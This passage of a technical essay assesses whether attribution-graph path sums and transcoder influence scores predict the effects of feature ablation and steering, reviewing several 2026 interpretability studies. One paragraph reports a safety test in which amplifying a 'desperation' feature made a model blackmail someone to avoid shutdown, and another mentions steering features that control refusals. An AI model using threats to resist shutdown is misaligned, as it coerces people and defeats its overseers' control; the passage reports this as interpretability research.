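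- Direct-effects patching keeps every later MLP output at its original value, so the change can reach the output only through the residual stream and attention heads.
- Constrained patching covers a chosen range of layers. It computes the new MLP outputs for that range once, clamps them, and lets the model run normally after the range ends. Inside the range, the change has no knock-on effects.
- Iterative patching, the library's default, recomputes later features layer by layer, so they respond to the change inside the range too.

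Suppose that in the toy graph a sits at layer 1 and b at layer 2, and that each writes only to its own layer. Ablating a then gives these results in the local replacement model:

| Method | b's contribution to y | y | Quantity tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-effects patching | stays at 8 | 8 | direct effect (+3) |
| Constrained patching, layers 1 and 2 | stays at 8 | 8 | direct effect (+3) |
| Constrained patching, layer 1 only | rises to 20 | 20 | total effect (−9) |
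| Iterative patching | rises to 20 | 20 | total effect (−9) |

When the range covers layers 1 and 2, b's preactivation still rises to 10, because a no longer writes into the stream that b reads. The MLP output is clamped, so this rise doesn't affect y.

Cross-layer features make the range harder to choose. Suppose a's direct effect of +3 on y consists of +1 written at layer 1 and +2 written at layer 3. With a range of layer 1 only, b responds fully, but a's write at layer 3 may stay in place, in which case y ends at 11 − 1 + 12 = 22. With a range of layers 1 to 3, a's whole direct effect disappears, but the clamp blocks b's response and y ends at 8. No range gives the 20 that the total effect predicts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that constrained patching makes a feature's entire effect difficult to measure. In their case studies they usually try several ranges and report the one with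 the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

Iterative patching avoids this trade-off, but within the patched range of layers it computes knock-on effects with the transcoder instead of the model's own MLPs. Any errors the transcoder makes in those effects carry over into the experiment's results. Ameisen and colleagues add that repeatedly encoding and decoding features lets errors cascade, and they prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

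### Which predictions can fail

An experiment with frozen attention patterns almost always confirms a direct edge, because it repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say the experiment and the edge are guaranteed to agree when the patched range extends to the target's layer.

On the path a→b→y, ablating a is nearly certain to raise b's preactivation, but y may not rise as predicted. The original model has no feature b, only an MLP whose neurons respond to the altered stream. According to the graph, the MLP's output should change along b's decoder vector, adding 2 to y for each unit of b. The transcoder learned this relationship from ordinary text, and an ablation can produce a stream unlike any in its training data.

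Prediction errors can compound along longer paths, which pass through more intermediate features. If each intermediate feature passed on 80% of the predicted change, a path with one would have 80% of its predicted effect, and a path with three would have about 51%. When a researcher suppresses "Dallas" features, a response in "Texas" features is therefore only weak evidence that a graph is accurate, and a fall in the score of "Austin" by the predicted amount is much stronger evidence.

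### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well influence predicts a feature's effect on the output by ablating every feature on 20 prompts, using constrained patching over several layer ranges. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after ablation, which is zero if the probabilities don't change and positive otherwise. On log scales, this divergence correlated most strongly with influence, less strongly with the direct edge to the output, and least with the feature's activation.

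This is good evidence for pruning by influence, because adding the indirect paths improved on the direct edge. It doesn't show that we can predict which way the output will move. If the toy model has a second candidate token with a constant score of 11, each token has a probability of 0.5. Ablating a then raises y to 20, and ablating b lowers it to 3. The divergences are about 3.8 and 3.3, so the measure has similar values for opposite changes. The predictors also didn't include signed total effects.

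In a second experiment on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each source feature and recorded the absolute change in every later feature's activation as a fraction of its original value. The Spearman correlation between this change and the source's influence on the later feature was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs identically. Few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect.

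Some of the gap between 0.72 and 1 may come from how influence is defined rather than from transcoder errors. In the toy graph, e has an influence of 1 on b, and a has an influence of 6/16. Ablating e lowers b from 4 to 0, a 100% change, while ablating a raises b from 4 to 10, a 150% change. Influence and ablation therefore rank e and a differently, even though the replacement model is exact here. Signed total effects divided by b's activation are +1 for e and −1.5 for a, which match the ablations in size and sign.

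The range of clamped layers also makes the result harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues clamped the MLP outputs from the source's layer to two layers above it, a choice they call arbitrary. For targets up to three layers above the source, the experiment therefore measured only direct effects, which are almost sure to agree with the edges. The clamp blocked paths through the features in between, but the influence scores for the same pairs include them. A single average over near and distant pairs can't show how well multi-step paths predict effects on distant features.

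### Perturbing both models

A third experiment compared the local replacement model with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed both at a single token position by adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction, or changing an earlier feature. They froze attention patterns in both models and subtracted the unperturbed run's activations at each later layer. The local replacement model could activate features that had been inactive, so this experiment covered more than the default graph contains.

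One layer after the intervention, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 point about 37 degrees apart, and their squared difference, relative to the squared size of either one, is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

The two figures are therefore consistent with a replacement model that gets the size of the change about right and its direction roughly right. A change only 0.6 times as large as the real one would give the same error. For the largest dictionary, the cosine similarity in the next layer ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and kinds of perturbation.

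The errors compounded over later layers. The predicted direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its predicted size could be badly wrong, more so with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause, because the original model rescales its activity after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarity. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest versions it grew slightly faster over later layers.

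Given these results, the total effect computed by summing paths is probably a usable estimate of an intervention's effect when the feature is a few layers below its target. When the effect passes through many layers, as it does for an early feature acting on the output, the predicted size is unreliable even if the direction is roughly right.

The experiments in the case studies nevertheless mostly succeeded, and Ameisen and colleagues note the apparent conflict. They describe that validation as very coarse. They usually changed several features at once, checked only the direction in which other feature groups and the output moved, and used the layer range with the strongest effect.

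In their test on 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph identified which groups of features would weaken but didn't determine the model's new answer. The graph has one pathway for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers inverted the features for a number ending in 6, the whole final-digit pathway weakened and the size pathway stayed mostly intact, as the graph implied. The model then answered 98, which has the same final digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, inverting the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

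### Why steering often takes more than ablation

Setting a feature to zero often has little visible effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change what the model writes. Adding a feature that was absent from a prompt often required an activation well above its typical level. They call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc, and suspect that features can have the role shown in the graph even when the experiments capture that role only partly.

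Simple arithmetic shows how an incomplete set of features leads to large factors. Suppose that the features a researcher changes carry a share s of some signal, and that error nodes or similar features outside the group carry the rest. Multiplying the features' activations by M changes the signal by (M − 1) × s of its original size. Removing the signal completely therefore requires

M = 1 − 1/s

M is −1 if the features carry half the signal and −5 if they carry a sixth. In practice, a strong factor may also be needed because the layer range excludes some of a feature's writes, or because later components compensate for the change.

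The drawback of a large factor is that it pushes later features towards their thresholds. Raising a in the toy graph lowered y at first, then increased it once b had switched off. An effect that appears only at a factor of −5 is evidence that a feature can move the output in a given direction, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed on the original prompt. Comparing it with a total effect would require measuring responses at several strengths and checking that they lie on a straight line through the original activation.

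### Pairs of features in an image generator

Mazur and colleagues ran a pairwise test on their transcoder graphs for image generation. For each graph, they ablated the top 30 features one at a time in the original model. They compared each feature's unsigned influence on the other 29 with the absolute changes in those features' preactivations, giving 870 ordered pairs per graph. Unlike the activation, the preactivation reflects the full change even when an ablation pushes a feature below its threshold.

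Like the language-model test, this one can't detect errors in sign, because both quantities are unsigned. The 870 pairs also include each pair of features in both directions. A later feature can't affect an earlier one within a single pass through the model, so at least 435 of the 870 should have zero influence and zero effect. Any correlation over all the pairs would be higher than one over only the pairs that could interact. The graphs came from targets the researchers had already chosen for case studies, which they say are not an independent sample.

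Predictions about image features also leave more of the computation unexplained than predictions about text features. In a pruned graph, feature nodes accounted for 46% of the preactivation of image features after removing the constant part, and error nodes accounted for another 30%. For text features, feature nodes accounted for 84%.

Two interventions in the same work test more directly what the edges mean. One concerned a feature for reflections in water and mirrors. Its graph had a single dominant source, another reflection feature one layer earlier. Setting that source to −30 times its activation removed or clearly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Applying the same factor to two other features from the source's layer, whose direct contributions were about 1% as large, left all 85 images unchanged. Annotators labelled the images without knowing the condition. The ranking of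 sources predicted which features affected the images, at least for this target.

The other intervention tested negative edges. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges to later features for cats. They used 36 generations from dog prompts for each condition:

| Intervention | Images in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|
| Invert the suppressing feature only (−60) | 0 of 36 |
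| Suppress the dog features only (−60) | 1 of 36 |
| Both (−30 and −20) | 13 of 36 |

If the negative edges were an artefact, inverting the suppressor should not have suppressed the dog features any further. It appears to have done so, but the researchers point out that the combined condition also used weaker factors, so the comparison changes two things at once. A factor of −60 changes a feature's contribution by 61 times its original size. These interventions test the direction of the effects, and path sums can't predict their size.

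### Finding the features behind a fact

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, compared several ways of choosing features by patching the chosen features and measuring the effects. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a public cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features. For each test, they used MEMIT, an existing editing method, to change one fact in the model's weights, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They built attribution graphs before and after the edit with the same transcoder and looked for features that appeared or disappeared.

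Their main score multiplies the change in a feature's activation by the change in its influence on the answer. They compared it with rankings of all nodes by influence, by activation and at random, choosing the same number of nodes each time. They then patched the chosen features in the unedited model, using constrained patching at various strengths and layer ranges. Switching on features that appeared after the edit should raise the new answer, and suppressing features that disappeared should lower the old one.

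Across 8 edits, single features rarely had much effect on the answer. Influence over the whole graph still did better than the change-based score at lowering the old answer, at every cut-off. The change-based score led only at raising the new answer, and only when the researchers first filtered out features that changed no more than they did on control prompts and then selected at least 5% of the rest. Ranking features by activation did no better than choosing them at random.

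Patching the top 5% of features together, over 24 edits, gave larger effects. The numbers are changes in the answer's score relative to the vocabulary average:

| Goal | Filter | Change-based score | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | no | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer | yes | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer | no | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer | yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

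Influence did about as well or better at lowering an answer that the model already gave. It did worse at introducing a new one, perhaps because it also ranks features that both answers share, such as those for cities in general. Of the five other scores that Friedman and Song tried, the four that involved influence performed like the main one. The fifth, which used only the changes in a feature's outgoing edges, did no better than random.

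The comparison supports choosing features by influence, with several reservations. It scores each node or group at its best strength and layer range, which Friedman and Song call an optimistic bound for single nodes. The single-node results come from pooled medians without a significance test. A score drop of 42 is far more than it takes to change a model's answer, so these interventions lie well outside the range where a path sum is linear. The transcoder also fitted the edited model less well. On the edited prompts, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, although completeness fell by only about 0.06.

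### Do a feature's targets show what it will do?

Features that look alike can have different effects. A study by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from the prompt "What is the color of grass?", which the model answers with "Green". Two features were active on the same token, promoted similar words and responded to similar texts. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", and inhibiting the other did nothing. This second feature was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and when the prompt instead asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue).

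To see whether this generalises, they collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 similar-looking features in which only one changed the model's answer on a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates, and varied the information it received. To find each feature's main downstream features, they ranked its connections by TWERA, the scaled virtual weight described earlier. A normalised rank of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and 0.5 is what guessing would give:

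| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.457 corresponds to an average position of 2.8 for the right feature and 0.355 to an average position of 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. The downstream features helped, but the improvement is small given that there were only ten groups. If the language model ranked each group once at random, the average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12. The researchers repeated each ranking in several orders, which reduces this noise but doesn't add groups. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

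The researchers also tried the idea on a safety test in which an AI assistant could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, only one had downstream features that suggested acting on desperation. Amplifying that feature made the model blackmail, while amplifying the others did not. This is only one case, and the researchers inferred the meaning of the connections from examples.

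*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* tests single links, so it is weaker evidence for path sums than its title might suggest. TWERA leaves out effects through attention heads, and because it averages over many texts, it describes what a feature usually does. An attribution graph for the grass prompt would leave out the hex-code features if they were inactive there, and the inert feature's influence on "Green" would probably be small. The study didn't compare TWERA with attribution graphs, though its groups of features would suit the comparison well.

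### Signed totals against unsigned influence

No published experiment appears to compare signed total effects with unsigned influence on the same ablations. The nearest test of signs is in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), which compares ways of predicting how ablating one sparse autoencoder feature changes a model's output. Gradients predicted the sign of the change correctly far more often than probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. A gradient through the original model resembles a total effect because it combines all the paths and keeps their signs. But it also includes paths through attention patterns and normalisation, which attribution graphs freeze, so the result doesn't directly apply to path sums.

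Work on steering still relies on unsigned scores. *CRaFT* (2026) looks for features that control whether a model refuses a request, and scores them by summing edge magnitudes over paths. Such a score can find features that matter for refusal, but it doesn't indicate whether to suppress or amplify each one to reduce refusals. The glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines influence as a signed contribution, but the procedure it refers to produces unsigned scores, and the ranking then uses absolute values.

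Comparing path sums directly with interventions would require few new tools. For every active feature on a set of prompts, researchers could compute the signed total effect on an output score from the edges and preactivations, then ablate the feature and record the signed change in the score. The informative features would be those whose direct and total effects have opposite signs. In the toy graph, for example, the direct edge of +3 from a predicts that ablating a will lower y, while the total effect of −9 predicts that it will raise y. The influence of a, 6/11, does not predict the direction of the change. Grouping the results by the number of layers between a feature and the output would also show how quickly the signs become unreliable as errors compound.

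One could run the same ablations twice, first with attention patterns frozen and then with them free to change. Ameisen and colleagues froze them in both models when comparing them, so their similarity figures don't measure effects through attention. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a feature may matter because it directs attention to the right name. A path sum could then predict the effect of removing the feature with attention frozen, but miss most of the effect in the real model when attention is free to change.
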